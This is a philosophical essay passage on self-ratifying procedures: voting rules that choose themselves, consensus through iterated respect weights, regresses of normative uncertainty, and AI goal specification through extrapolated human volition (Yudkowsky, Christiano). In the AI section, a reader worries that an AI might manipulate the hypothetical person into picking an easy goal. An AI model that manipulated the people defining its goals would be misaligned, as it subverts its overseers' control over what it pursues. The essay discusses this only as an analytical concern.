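The economist Semih Koray proposed a test that gives the rule in force no such advantage. A group uses its current voting rule to choose from a list of several rules, including the current one. Koray assumes that people care only about results, so each voter ranks the rules by how much she likes the option each rule would pick. The current rule passes the test, and is called self-selective, if it picks itself.

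Passing this test once is easy. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives an example with nineteen voters and four options, which we can take to be cities for a club's annual trip.

| Members | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Avignon | Cork | Bruges | Dresden |
| 4 | Bruges | Avignon | Cork | Dresden |
| 5 | Cork | Avignon | Bruges | Dresden |
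| 6 | Dresden | Bruges | Avignon | Cork |

Under plurality voting, the city with the most first choices wins, so the club goes to Dresden. If the top two cities go to a run-off, Cork beats Dresden by 13 to 6. Under the Borda count, a first choice earns three points, a second two and a third one, and Avignon wins with 36 points to Bruges's 33. Under a fourth rule, the winner is the city that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. Bruges does this, beating Avignon and Cork by 10 to 9 each and Dresden by 13 to 6.

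Now the club votes on which of the four rules to use. Each member ranks the rules in the order she ranked the cities they would select, so the six who want Dresden put plurality first. Each rule therefore wins when it is used to count the votes. The same would happen in a vote on how to choose the rule, and in every vote after that. The club has four endless series of approvals, all equally orderly, that lead to four different cities.

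Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, asked which rules would pass every time. His theorem concerns rules that pick one winner from any finite set of options, when voters may rank the options in any order without ties. It uses four definitions:

- A rule is neutral if the names of the options make no difference to it.
- It is unanimous if it picks whatever all the voters rank first, when there is such an option.
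- It is dictatorial if one particular voter always gets her first choice.
- It is universally self-selective if it picks itself for every set of options, every combination of rankings and every finite list of neutral rules that includes it.

Voters are indifferent between two rules that pick the same option, and a rule is self-selective if it picks itself under at least one way of breaking these ties. Koray proved that a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial.

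A dictatorship passes because the dictator likes no rule better than the one that always gives her what she wants, so when she chooses among rules, she can choose that one. The unanimity condition is needed to exclude a rule that always gives one voter her last choice. That rule also passes the test, since no rule on the list is worse for her.

Other rules fail because a critic can choose which rules they compete against. Suppose two voters rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda count gives four points for first place, three for second, and so on down to zero for last, so b wins with nine points to a's eight. The three voters then use the Borda count to choose between the Borda count and dictatorship by the first voter, which would pick a. Two of them prefer a to b, so they choose the dictatorship. Option b won the first vote because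 the third voter ranked a last, but how far down she ranked it doesn't matter when there are only two rules to rank.

A rule that relies on two-way votes runs into a different problem. If three voters rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, two of them prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Whatever the rule picks, another rule would pick something two of the voters prefer, so a majority would choose that rule instead. A rule can survive every such challenge only if the way it ranks two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. Koray shows that a rule always passes his test exactly when it meets two conditions from Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, and among neutral and unanimous rules only dictatorships meet both.

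Countries usually consider one replacement voting rule at a time, as New Zealand did in 1993 and the United Kingdom in 2011. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) proves that limiting the choice to one rival doesn't help, because a neutral rule that picks itself over each rival separately also picks itself from every longer list. It helps much more if voters' rankings always produce an option that, like Bruges, beats each of the others in a two-way vote. Majority voting then passes every time, and no other neutral and unanimous rule that treats all voters alike does.

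Koray and Slinko also weaken the test by barring any rival that might pick an option when there is another that every voter prefers. They find that some rules other than dictatorships then pass. Few people would object to this restriction, but they put it in a constitution that limits which rules the voters may consider, so the rule that passes didn't have to win approval for the restriction.

If a panel's procedure must approve itself against every rival, whatever the judges think, the panel must therefore let one judge decide everything or give up one of Koray's other conditions. If the procedure has to approve itself only on the question at hand, several procedures may pass, as they do for the club. One could resist this choice by denying that judges care only about results. Koray and Slinko mention work by Houy, who assumes that people judge voting rules on their own merits. A voter might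 then object to dictatorship even when it would benefit her. But voters could still disagree about those merits, and they would need a rule for settling the disagreement.

### Voting until the rules agree

In *Social Mechanism Design*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) claim that an endless series of rules for choosing rules isn't a problem in practice, because people's preferences about rules are bound to have limited complexity. This is plausible, since hardly anyone has a view about how to choose the rule for choosing the rule for choosing a rule. But the series then ends because people have run out of opinions, and that gives them no reason to think it ended in the right place.

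Suzuki and Horita suggest that a group has a better reason to stop voting on rules once it no longer matters which rule it uses. *Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules* (2017) explains that, under their proposal, votes about rules converge if every rule on the menu at some level ultimately leads to the same result.

Suppose ten of fourteen people rank three options a, b, c, and the other four rank them b, c, a. Plurality and the Borda count both pick a. A third rule, anti-plurality, picks the option that the fewest people rank last, which is b. The fourteen people then vote on the three rules. The ten prefer both plurality and the Borda count to anti-plurality. Suppose six of them put the Borda count first and four put plurality first, while the other four people rank anti-plurality first and plurality second. Plurality now picks the Borda count, while the Borda count and anti-plurality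 both pick plurality. All three therefore lead to a, so further votes on the rules would not change the result.

Suzuki and Horita calculate the probability that the votes can converge for a very large group with three options and these three rules. It is 98.2 percent if each person is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, and 98.8 percent if every way of dividing the group among those rankings is equally likely. Convergence is this likely even though, on the first assumption, at least two of the rules pick different options at the outset about 46.5 percent of the time. In almost all the cases where the votes can't converge, the three rules pick three different options and the group is stuck, as the club was.

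People's rankings aren't random, however, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often a real group would escape the regress. The group must also have agreed on which rules to consider. If some members want to add a fourth rule and others don't, they need a way to decide that first. And although convergence spares the fourteen people an argument about procedure, it doesn't show that a was the better choice, since a won because ten people preferred it and four didn't.

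### Who counts as reasonable?

The voters so far have disagreed about rules but not about who may vote. John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) raises the question of membership. Rawls wanted to justify a society's basic principles to people with very different religions and philosophies. He held that such principles must be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, and that nobody has to claim they are true. Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, argues that this requirement can't avoid all claims to truth.

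Rawls requires a political justification to be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, which in effect gives each of them a veto. Nobody is reasonable all the time, so Estlund suggests that we can think of these citizens as hypothetical people who always are, which makes them a panel. But the requirement is itself part of Rawls's justification. If it applies to itself, reasonable citizens must also be able to accept it, including its account of who is reasonable. Estlund thinks it would be disingenuous to exempt it. The requirement protects people from having principles imposed on them that they reasonably reject, which is also a reason not to impose the requirement itself on those who reasonably reject it.

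Suppose the requirement gave the veto to redheads instead. It would then have to be acceptable to all redheads, and many of them would find it absurd. To pass its own test, the requirement has to give the veto to a group whose members all accept that each of them has a veto and that nobody else does. Estlund calls such a group insular.

Reasonable citizens might form an insular group, but so might many others. Estlund's example is the Branch Davidians, a religious sect. If each Branch Davidian believed that political principles must be acceptable to all Branch Davidians but need not be acceptable to anyone else, the sect would pass the test just as Rawls's citizens do. The sect's small size would not disqualify it as an authority over everyone, because the test considers only its members' views, and they find its authority plausible. We also can't give every insular group a veto, because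 each group denies that the others have one.

Estlund concludes that the theory must claim one definition of the group is true. He wants this to be the theory's only "point of contact with the moral truth". The definition must still be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, but their acceptance doesn't give it its authority. Other principles don't have to be true. Similarly, a court may rely on statements that both sides agree to treat as facts, whether or not they are true, but only because some rule about trials really does permit it. In a later essay, *The Truth in Political Liberalism*, Estlund still accepts that political coercion needs a justification in terms acceptable to all reasonable points of view.

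A Branch Davidian can also claim that his definition is the true one. Estlund admits this but replies that the two claims aren't equally good, since at most one of them is true. His reply needs only a thin notion of truth, which expressivists can accept. He leaves open what makes moral claims true, so that people with different philosophies can accept his argument.

An idealizer can't leave that open. Estlund raises a similar problem for the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that no reasonable person could reject. If the theory has authority because reasonable people accept it, any insular group could claim the same for its own version. If its authority doesn't depend on anyone's acceptance, the theory rests on a moral fact that it didn't construct. Rawls wrote that "we must have some material, as it were, from which to begin."

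Defenders of Rawls could answer that reasonable citizens should carry on without calling the Branch Davidians mistaken. Rawls feared that claiming truth for a political view would be sectarian and divisive. But Estlund thinks these citizens are committed to believing that the sect is wrong, even if they don't say so, because if the sect were right, it would have the veto instead of reasonable citizens.

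Some more recent defenders deny that citizens must have such consistent beliefs. They say people can agree on principles and live by them without working out whether their agreement makes sense only if one of the principles is true. If so, Estlund asks more of reasonable people than a political consensus requires. They are probably right about how a consensus survives, since most citizens never ask who should have a veto over principles. But their view doesn't explain to someone outside the consensus why its members' objections count and hers don't.

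## Endless levels that settle on one answer

A veto counts a person's objection completely or not at all, but people can also give one another's opinions partial weight. An editor, for example, might trust a colleague's ear for poetry half as much as her own. Lehrer and Wagner (1981), in *Convergence to Consensus*, two mathematical chapters of their book *Rational Consensus in Science and Society*, work out what happens when the members of a group do this at every level. They act first as raters, then as judges of raters, then as judges of those judges, and so on without end. Lehrer and Wagner apply the theory to politics, ethics, science and language. Carlsmith considered the hope that further levels of checking would eventually stop changing the conclusion, and in this model we can calculate whether they do.

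### Two raters and their judges

Suppose A and B are rating a plan for a public garden. A gives it 10 and B gives it 0. Each respects the other's judgement to some extent. A gives his own rating a weight of 0.7 and B's a weight of 0.3, while B gives A's rating a weight of 0.4 and her own 0.6. A's new rating is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and B's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.

They still disagree because they differ on how much each rating should count. But they can also weigh each other as judges of raters. If they use the same weights again, A combines his own view that his rating deserves a weight of 0.7 with B's view that it deserves only 0.4. His rating now gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61, which lowers his figure to 6.1. The same method raises B's figure to 5.2.

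| Level | A's figure | B's figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Judges of raters | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Judges of those judges | 6.1 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| Next level | 5.83 | 5.56 | 0.27 |
| Next level | 5.749 | 5.668 | 0.081 |
| Limit | 40/7 | 40/7 | 0 |

Each level shrinks the gap between the two figures to three-tenths of its previous size, and both figures approach 40/7, or about 5.71. If W is the table of weights and v the list of ratings, the figures at level n are Wⁿv. As n grows, both rows of Wⁿ approach 4/7 and 3/7, so A and B come to agree about how much each rating should count as well as about the garden. Lehrer and Wagner describe consensus as the limit of the powers of a single table of weights. They first assume that each person is equally skilled at every level of judging, but their extended model drops that assumption.

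Ten levels are enough to settle the verdict to within 0.0001. The gap is smaller than that after the tenth level, and an average of two numbers can't lie outside them, so the weights A and B use at higher levels can't change the verdict by more. Carlsmith's ten copies couldn't explain why there weren't a hundred of them, but A and B can justify stopping at ten levels because going on to a hundred would make no noticeable difference.

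### When the gap stays open

If A and B each trust only themselves, their figures stay at 10 and 0 forever. If each trusts only the other, they swap figures at every level and never agree.

A less obvious failure occurs when they always listen to each other, but less at each level. Suppose the weight each gives the other is 1/4 for raters, 1/16 for judges of raters, 1/64 at the next level, and so on. The gap falls from 10 to 5, then to 4.375, then to about 4.24. The later reductions are so small that the gap never closes, and A settles at about 7.1 while B settles at about 2.9.

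Shrinking respect doesn't always have this effect. If the weights are 1/4, 1/6, 1/8, 1/10 and so on, the gap falls to 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. After n levels it is 10/(n + 1), so it disappears in the limit. When two people give each other weights a and b at some level, the gap is multiplied by 1 − a − b at that level. As long as each always gives the other less than half, the gap closes if the sum of the weights grows without limit and stays open if the sum is finite. The weights 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on add up to only 1/3, so they leave a gap.

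It is hard to say how quickly A's respect for B ought to decline. He probably knows little about her skill at judging judges of judges, but he knows just as little about his own, and the weights depend on how the two compare. A modest person might therefore choose equal weights, which would close the gap, while a stubborn one might favor his own judgment. Whether A and B have a consensus then depends on attitudes they have never formed.

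Larger groups can also use the same weights at every level. They reach consensus from every set of starting ratings exactly when, after some number of levels, at least one member's original rating has some influence on everyone's revised rating. This influence can be indirect: if A gives weight to B and B gives weight to C, then C influences A even if A gives C no weight. A group split into two factions that give each other no weight doesn't meet the condition.

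But this condition doesn't require respect to be mutual. Suppose the altruist rates helping strangers at 10 and the egoist rates it at 0. She gives his opinion a weight of 0.1, and he gives hers none. Her rating falls to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, and approaches 0. They agree on egoism because only she takes the other's opinion into account. The egoist gets his way without having to persuade anyone that he should, like the dictator in Koray's theorem about voting rules.

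### Why should the weights bind anyone?

*Consensus through respect* (Wagner 1978) describes earlier versions of the model, by French and Harary, in which each weight measured one person's power to influence another's opinion. People might not know how much power others had over them, or might resent it. In Lehrer's version, disinterested experts freely give weight to one another out of respect for their expertise. The arithmetic is the same in both versions, so A and B end up at 40/7 whether B respects A or fears him. Any authority the result has over B must therefore come from her reasons for giving A that weight.

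Lehrer thought consistency required people to accept the result. Martini (2011), in *Consensus and Disagreement in Small Committees*, quotes his claim that disagreement among experts must come from incomplete exchange of information, dogmatism or a failure to grasp the mathematics. If A refuses to average his opinion with B's, he in effect gives B's opinion no weight, which is inconsistent if he believes it deserves some.

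This is a reasonable complaint about someone who won't listen at all, but it is less convincing against someone who averages once and stops. When A moved from 10 to 7, he took B's rating into account. He learns nothing more about the garden from B's move from 0 to 4, but he does learn what she thinks of him as a rater, which is some reason to move again. By the tenth level, however, he needs an opinion about her skill at a kind of judging that neither of them has ever done. The model can use 0.3 again, but A may reasonably deny that this number reflects his opinion.

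Idealizers also have to explain what the weights mean. If A and B were forecasting rainfall, the weights could reflect how accurate each had been in the past. Judges whose verdict makes things valuable have no such record. The weights could instead express concern, as when a host takes account of a guest's dislike of fish. Repeated averaging then makes more sense, since a host who wants to agree with his guest has a reason to keep moving as long as they differ. But on this reading the altruist would be the one to give way, because she has concern for others and the egoist doesn't. It also takes people's actual concerns as given, without asking anyone to ratify them.

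Averaging also requires opinions that come in degrees. Martini illustrates this with King Solomon, who offered to divide a baby between two women who each claimed to be its mother. Similarly, Ana can't partly become a nun. She could average several judges' ratings of each life and choose the life with the higher result, but only if all the judges use the same scale.

### Uncertain at every level

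A and B never doubted that they should average. But a person who is unsure what is valuable may also be unsure which rule to follow under that uncertainty, then unsure how to deal with this second uncertainty, and so on. Philip Trammell proved that such a series can still settle on a definite answer. Tarsney discusses this result in *Metanormative Regress* (2024) as a possible escape from the regress. He calls the strength of the reasons for an option its "choiceworthiness".

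Suppose Joe thinks galaxy Joe's mirrored machines are equally likely to be worth 96 or nothing, and he is certain the puppies are worth 40. One rule is to go by the average, or expected, value. A more cautious rule is to take the halfway point between the expected value and the worst possibility. The machines are worth 48 under the first rule and 24 under the second, so Joe should choose the machines under the first rule and the puppies under the second.

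Joe gives each rule a probability of one half, so at the next level he is uncertain between 48 and 24. He can apply the same two rules to this uncertainty. The first now gives 36, and the second gives 30, halfway between 36 and 24. Both are below 40, so both rules favour the puppies. The following level gives 33 and 31.5, and the figures for the machines approach 32 as the levels continue.

If the puppies had been worth exactly 32, the two options would have been equally good in the limit. But at every finite level the first rule would have put the machines slightly above 32 and the second slightly below. Joe would never find the tie by working through the levels one at a time, though he could prove it in a few lines of algebra.

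The theorem requires more than a person who tries hard to be reasonable. Each of its assumptions excludes something.

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Every rule measures options on one shared scale, on which the size of a difference has a meaning | Rules that only rank options, and values that outweigh others infinitely |
| Every rule evaluates every option in every situation | A rule that compares two options only when one is better however the uncertainty turns out |
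| The person takes only finitely many rules seriously at each level | Someone who gives some probability to infinitely many rules |
| Every rule compromises, so if the possible values differ, its answer lies strictly between the lowest and the highest | Judging an option only by its worst or best possibility |
| Small changes in the values produce only small changes in a rule's answer | Rules whose answers jump |
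| The correct rule is the same at every level | Treating doubts about values differently from doubts about rules |

The shared scale is a large assumption for an idealizer. To compare the altruist's judges with the egoist's, we would have to know how the altruist's 10 compares with the egoist's. Trammell argues that if the regress must have some solution, then providing one counts in favour of a shared scale. An idealizer can't use that argument, because she has to show that the regress has a solution.

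The requirement to compromise also excludes views that people hold. Tarsney points out that it rules out acting on the moral theory one thinks most probable. Trammell himself worried about how much influence an uncompromising rule could have. Suppose a woman thinks an option has a 99 percent chance of being worth 1 and a 1 percent chance of being worth nothing. At every level she gives 99 percent probability to the expected-value rule and 1 percent to a rule based only on the worst case. Each level multiplies the expected-value rule's figure by 0.99, so by the 917th level even that figure is below 0.0001, because of a rule she thinks is almost certainly wrong. If she also gives some probability to a rule based only on the best case, the range of answers never shrinks.

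### Levels after all the finite ones

Trammell has a second theorem that doesn't need the last two assumptions in the table. Without them, the range of answers may stop shrinking before it reaches a point, as it did when A and B were left with a gap of 4.2. The question of what to do about the remaining gap then belongs to a new level, which comes after every level numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Another level follows that one, and the series continues through what mathematicians call the transfinite ordinals.

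If every rule compromises, the lowest answer rises at each new level as long as a gap remains. Each rise passes over at least one fraction, and no two rises pass over the same one. There are only as many fractions as counting numbers, and there are far more transfinite levels than that. The rises must therefore stop at some level, which can happen only if the gap has closed.

This is ingenious, but it gives up much of what made convergence attractive. After all the finite levels, A is at 7.1 and B is at 2.9. If both weight the two figures equally at the next level, they agree on 5. If both give A's figure nine-tenths of the weight, they agree on about 6.7. A and B could ignore the distant levels when their weights stayed the same, but here the weights at a level beyond every finite one determine the answer.

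Both theorems also require some certainty. Joe may doubt any particular rule, but he has to be sure that the answer lies between the extremes. If he doubted that too, he would need another rule for the doubt, and the theorems don't show that the resulting series would settle. Trammell says that people have to commit to some assumptions, though weaker ones than a complete decision rule. So although the series has no last level, the doubting has to stop at the commitment to compromise.

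### A norm that binds whatever people believe

Tarsney thinks we should openly accept a stopping point. He imagines a woman who can calculate without limit but has no special insight into which norms are correct, where a norm classifies options as permissible or impermissible. Suppose a norm can bind her only if she believes it, and she can act on a norm she doubts only if a higher norm permits it. Since she ought to have at least a little doubt about norms at every level, she would never be permitted to do anything. Tarsney finds this unacceptable and concludes that at least one norm binds people whether or not they believe it.

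Andrew Sepielli had suggested an easier way out, which distinguishes the doubts people feel from those they merely have. He can play a guitar chord without hesitation, although he wouldn't bet his life on what the strings are. Similarly, people can act on a norm when they feel no doubt about it. Like Frankfurt's "saving fatigue", this explains how people manage to act, but Sepielli concedes that losing the feeling of doubt doesn't show that it is safe to go ahead.

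Tarsney also has an argument that doesn't depend on the regress. Suppose norms of rationality applied only to people who thought them more likely than not to be correct. A woman who was 47 percent confident that rationality required her to see a doctor could then infer with certainty that it didn't. Worse, if believing that something was rational made it rational, it would be hard to say what the belief was about, and self-ratification has the same problem.

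Brian Weatherson and others give this status to the true moral theory, so that people who reject that theory on good evidence ought to follow it anyway. Tarsney answers with a case from Abelard Podgorski. A safe option is worth 0, and a gamble has an even chance of each of two outcomes. On one theory, the first outcome is worth 1 and the second is worth −2. On a rival theory, the values are reversed. The gamble has an expected value of −0.5 on either theory, so the safe option is better whichever theory is true. But suppose someone choosing between them knows that the first outcome will occur only if the first theory is true, and the second only if the second is. She can be certain that the gamble will be worth 1, yet according to the true theory she ought to refuse it.

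Tarsney himself chooses the enkratic principle, which requires people to act on their beliefs about what they have reason to do. Its weakest form is that someone who is certain she ought to do something is irrational if she doesn't do it. For uncertain cases, he uses maximizing expected choiceworthiness, though he doesn't insist on that version. The regress stops because doubts about the principle are doubts about what is rational, which he distinguishes from beliefs about what counts for or against an option. A woman who is convinced that the principle is false may still have the same reasons to see a doctor.

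The principle can give a different answer from Trammell's limit. For Joe, the machines have an expected value of 48 and the puppies are worth 40, so under the principle he should choose the machines. He should choose the puppies under the endless series, because he also gives some probability to the cautious rule. Joe could complain that the principle ignores half of what he believes about how to decide. Tarsney would have to reply that a belief about how to decide isn't a reason for or against the machines. That reply is consistent, but someone who is unsure how much risk to accept may not find it easy to separate such beliefs from reasons.

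### Can an anti-realist accept the norm?

The enkratic principle is about rationality, not value, so an anti-realist about value could accept it as an independent fact without contradicting herself. But if she demands that realists explain how there could be independent facts about goodness, she should give a similar explanation of how there could be an independent requirement to act on one's beliefs about goodness.

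She could instead say that the principle is part of what it is to believe that one has a reason, much as Street treats the rule about taking necessary means as part of valuing an end. This answer works well for the weakest form of the principle. If a woman says she is certain she ought to see a doctor but is not at all inclined to go, we may doubt that she believes it. The answer works less well for maximizing expected value, because a person who is more cautious than that rule allows clearly still has beliefs about her reasons.

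An expressivist can apply the principle even to people who reject it, as Gibbard's observer applies her norms to the starving girl. But a critic can apply a different principle in the same way.

None of these answers would give an idealizer her standard of value, because the principle starts from people's beliefs about value. Suppose the altruist is unsure whether to heed judges who have read the novel. To maximize expected value, she needs a probability that they are the right judges. If nothing yet makes any judges the right ones, there is nothing for the probability to be about. She can use the principle to act sensibly when she is unsure which panel is the standard, but only after something else has made one of them the standard.

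### Which series to take to the limit

The philosophers Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson showed that an endless chain of reasons for belief can also produce a definite result. Suppose each statement in a chain has a probability of 0.9 if the next statement is true and 0.3 if it is false. The probability of the first is then 0.3 plus 0.6 times the probability of the second, and so on down the chain. The total is 0.3 + 0.18 + 0.108 + … = 0.75. Even with only ten links, the result would stay within 0.01 of 0.75 whether the statement at the far end was certainly true or certainly false. Each link adds some support of its own, whereas Anne's sugar was all borrowed. The usual objection is that the figures 0.9 and 0.3 need support too. If we changed 0.3 to 0.1, the same endless chain would produce 0.5. We could support each figure with another chain, but that chain would contain figures of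 its own.

The final rating A and B reach also depends on their weights and on how they combine their ratings. Suppose they had rated the garden at 9 and 1. With the original weights, repeated averaging leads both of them to about 5.57. Repeatedly taking a geometric average, which multiplies the ratings after raising each to the power of its weight, leads both to about 3.51. If the town builds only gardens that score at least 4, it builds this one under the first method but not under the second.

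Both methods make the distant levels irrelevant, so an endless series need not leave the verdict unsettled. Votes about voting rules can settle in the same way when every available rule selects the same option. But A and B still need a reason to take one method to its limit rather than the other, and convergence doesn't give them one, because both methods converge. If they ask a panel to choose, its members will need some way to combine their own opinions.

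The altruist's procedures P and Q converge even faster, since each gives the same answer at every level. She could go as far as she liked along either series without learning which one to follow.

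## Letting extrapolated human judgement set an AI system's goals

Engineers who want an AI system to pursue whatever idealized people would endorse have to choose a procedure and write it down, whereas the altruist can put off choosing between P and Q indefinitely. Yudkowsky (2004) described one such procedure in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, for a future system powerful enough to reshape the world. He warned that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and he thought that any short list of moral principles would leave out most of what people care about. He therefore wanted the system to work out what humanity would want and act on that.

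Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, which he would choose if he knew the facts. So far this is like the petrol case. But Fred comes from an island where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and Yudkowsky also wants to consult his volition about how to program an AI. Fred would need years of education to form a view, and they might change him so much that he would not now recognize the person he would become.

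### Eight clauses

Yudkowsky gives his definition "in poetic terms". It describes what people would wish under four conditions, then adds two clauses about the results and two about the extrapolation.

| Clause | What it asks for | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Fred learns which box holds the diamond | the people |
| "thought faster" | After another week's thought, someone sees an easier way to reach a banana | the people |
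| "were more the people we wished we were" | Fred's wish to be free of hatred counts against what he wants out of hatred | the people |
| "had grown up farther together" | People's views develop through contact with others, as they do in life | the people |
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | The system leaves options open where humanity's course is unpredictable | the results |
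| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | The system acts on strong agreement between people | the results |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Only those desires count that a person would want to count | the extrapolation |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The system may rewrite the procedure or replace it | the extrapolation |

The third clause goes well beyond correcting mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but really he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition because Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by his earlier plan. This is a reason to side with the wish, and Carlsmith found no such reason in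 the case of Harriet and her sadistic desire. But it depends on how Fred is going to develop, since in worse company his hatred might grow and the wish might fade.

The last two clauses introduce ratification. Before working out what Fred wants done, the system checks which of his desires he wants it to count. An angry Fred and a calm Fred may give different answers, so the system already needs a way to decide which Fred to ask.

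### How much agreement?

Agreement determines whether the system acts at all. It depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky names three things that weaken a volition's influence. *Spread* is unpredictability in what a person would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he had one and would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now.

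Distance and spread in an extrapolation weaken the case for granting a request much faster than the case for heeding a warning. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky doubts that this is a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but thinks it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

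The rule is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't settle Joe's choice between the puppies and the mirrored machines. Galaxy Joe asks for the machines and warns that creating the puppies would be a terrible mistake. If the system heeds the warning and discounts the request, Joe may get neither.

Yudkowsky doesn't assume that people's volitions will converge. If they are too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the system to call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing. A procedure that is allowed to return no answer doesn't have to produce an unfounded one, but it then gives no guidance on the questions where people most need it.

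Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this while writing. If altering the procedure took broad agreement, people might never escape the programmers' first version, since removing that requirement would itself take broad agreement. Barbera and Jackson's committee has the same problem once it adopts unanimity. Yudkowsky therefore moved his detailed rules about agreement out of the starting procedure, except where they wouldn't block better rules.

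### The version somebody has to write

Before the system can find out how people want it to extrapolate them, it needs a procedure that works well enough to get an answer. Programmers have to supply this procedure, which Yudkowsky calls the "initial dynamic", so it goes on the list without review, as P would if the altruist put it there herself. The people it extrapolates can then replace it, perhaps with something that doesn't extrapolate anyone.

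Yudkowsky hoped that this would let programmers succeed despite an imperfect start. He saw that different satisfactory starts might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own criterion, which are fixed points of the kind that P and Q illustrated. He suggested that the system could survey the possible starting and final procedures and consider what extrapolated philosophers would think of them. If several were still acceptable, he wouldn't mind which one humanity got, provided the resulting future was a nice place to live. Many people could accept that about two pleasant futures, but the altruist couldn't if one of them belonged to the egoists, even though the egoists would find it very nice.

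The programmers also have to choose the members of the panel. Yudkowsky starts with the people who exist today and would let them decide in the next round whether to admit chimpanzees. He rejects a system that gives each person their own extrapolated wish because, he argues, separate individuals would have no way to revise the rules between them, whereas a joint panel could later give everyone control over their own affairs. He also worries that the mind of a six-month-old, extrapolated alone, might contain no wish to become an ordinary adult, and he would let the majority take an interest in what happens to the infant. He admits that this is a moral question without an obvious answer, but his choice of a joint panel already means that the panel will be the one to answer it.

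Yudkowsky's best defence of the starting point is a thought experiment about advising an opponent. Suppose some al-Qaeda programmers, cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, consider what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was building the same system. He would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an. They could more usefully tell him to distrust his present opinions, to consult a version of himself who knew more, and to include everyone else in the world. They should then take this advice themselves.

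The argument gives enemies a reason to accept a common procedure without first agreeing about values, which none of the voting rules could do. But it can persuade only people who think they may be badly wrong, and a consistent Caligula needn't think so. It also recommends extrapolation without specifying how much. Yudkowsky imagines that he and the terrorists would both leave that question to extrapolated selves they could still understand.

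One technical problem resembles Joe's difficulty in choosing whatever he would choose. The system predicts what people will come to value, but its own decisions help shape those values. Yudkowsky was still looking for an order of evaluation that would prevent an infinite recursion.

### A brain with centuries to think

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify a goal precisely enough for an AI to pursue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" to mean describing a way to arrive at a goal instead of stating the goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes the sketch. We write down a mathematical model of one human brain and describe an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's utility function, which scores possible outcomes, is whatever function the brain comes up with. The person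 in the model has a computer and ample resources, so she can build better thinkers than herself and let them continue the work.

Nobody has to run the model, but the AI would have to estimate what the brain would say. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰", which is easy to state and very hard to compute, though a mathematician might estimate it.

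If the person would eventually finish, the sketch yields exactly one answer, because it fixes one brain and one environment. Another brain, or the same brain with a different library, might produce a different function. The summary quotes a saying from its author's friend that philosophy is a game with a goal but no rules. The definition picks out one result, but that doesn't make the result right, since someone who spent centuries playing such a game could end up almost anywhere.

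Christiano thought the sketch was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but it was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. One reader worried that the AI might influence the hypothetical person into choosing a goal that is easy to achieve. If she tried to predict the AI's behaviour before deciding, the AI would have a motive to behave in whatever way led her to choose such a goal.

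### Small steps

Nine years later, in his comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano preferred small steps, each ratifying the next, because he didn't want to accept just any process that approves of itself. People who are fending off disasters or competing with one another are badly placed to work out what is good. They could first imagine themselves without those pressures, then trust those imagined selves to choose the next improvement.

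Christiano thought this would soon become less useful. After a few steps the most obvious and urgent problems would be gone, leaving people with hard questions about which ways of idealizing are best. He also admitted that even the apparently simple steps involve value judgements. People have conflicting desires, and different improvements can strengthen different ones. The problem is more visible in groups. If a council starts by giving its best debaters extra votes, it changes who will decide on the next reform.

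A series of approved steps can end somewhere that the person who started would reject. Suppose an altruist gives strangers' interests 100 percent of the weight she gives her own. She can make a change that helps her think more clearly but lowers that weight by five percentage points, and she considers this a good trade. The slightly less altruistic person she becomes agrees, and makes another change of the same size. After twenty steps she thinks very clearly and gives strangers no weight at all. The woman who took the first step would have refused to give up all her concern for strangers for any amount of clarity, and approving of her immediate successor did not commit her to approving of everyone that successor would approve of.

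The altruist could keep a veto over any step that takes the weight below 80 percent, which would stop the series after four steps. Yudkowsky discusses a similar safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He was unsure whether to include one. He points out that even most American abolitionists in 1800, if shown the year 2000, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A veto held by the starting person blocks moral progress as well as moral decay. In choosing 80 percent rather than 50, the altruist decides how far to trust her present self over the people she might become.

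### Designers who disagree

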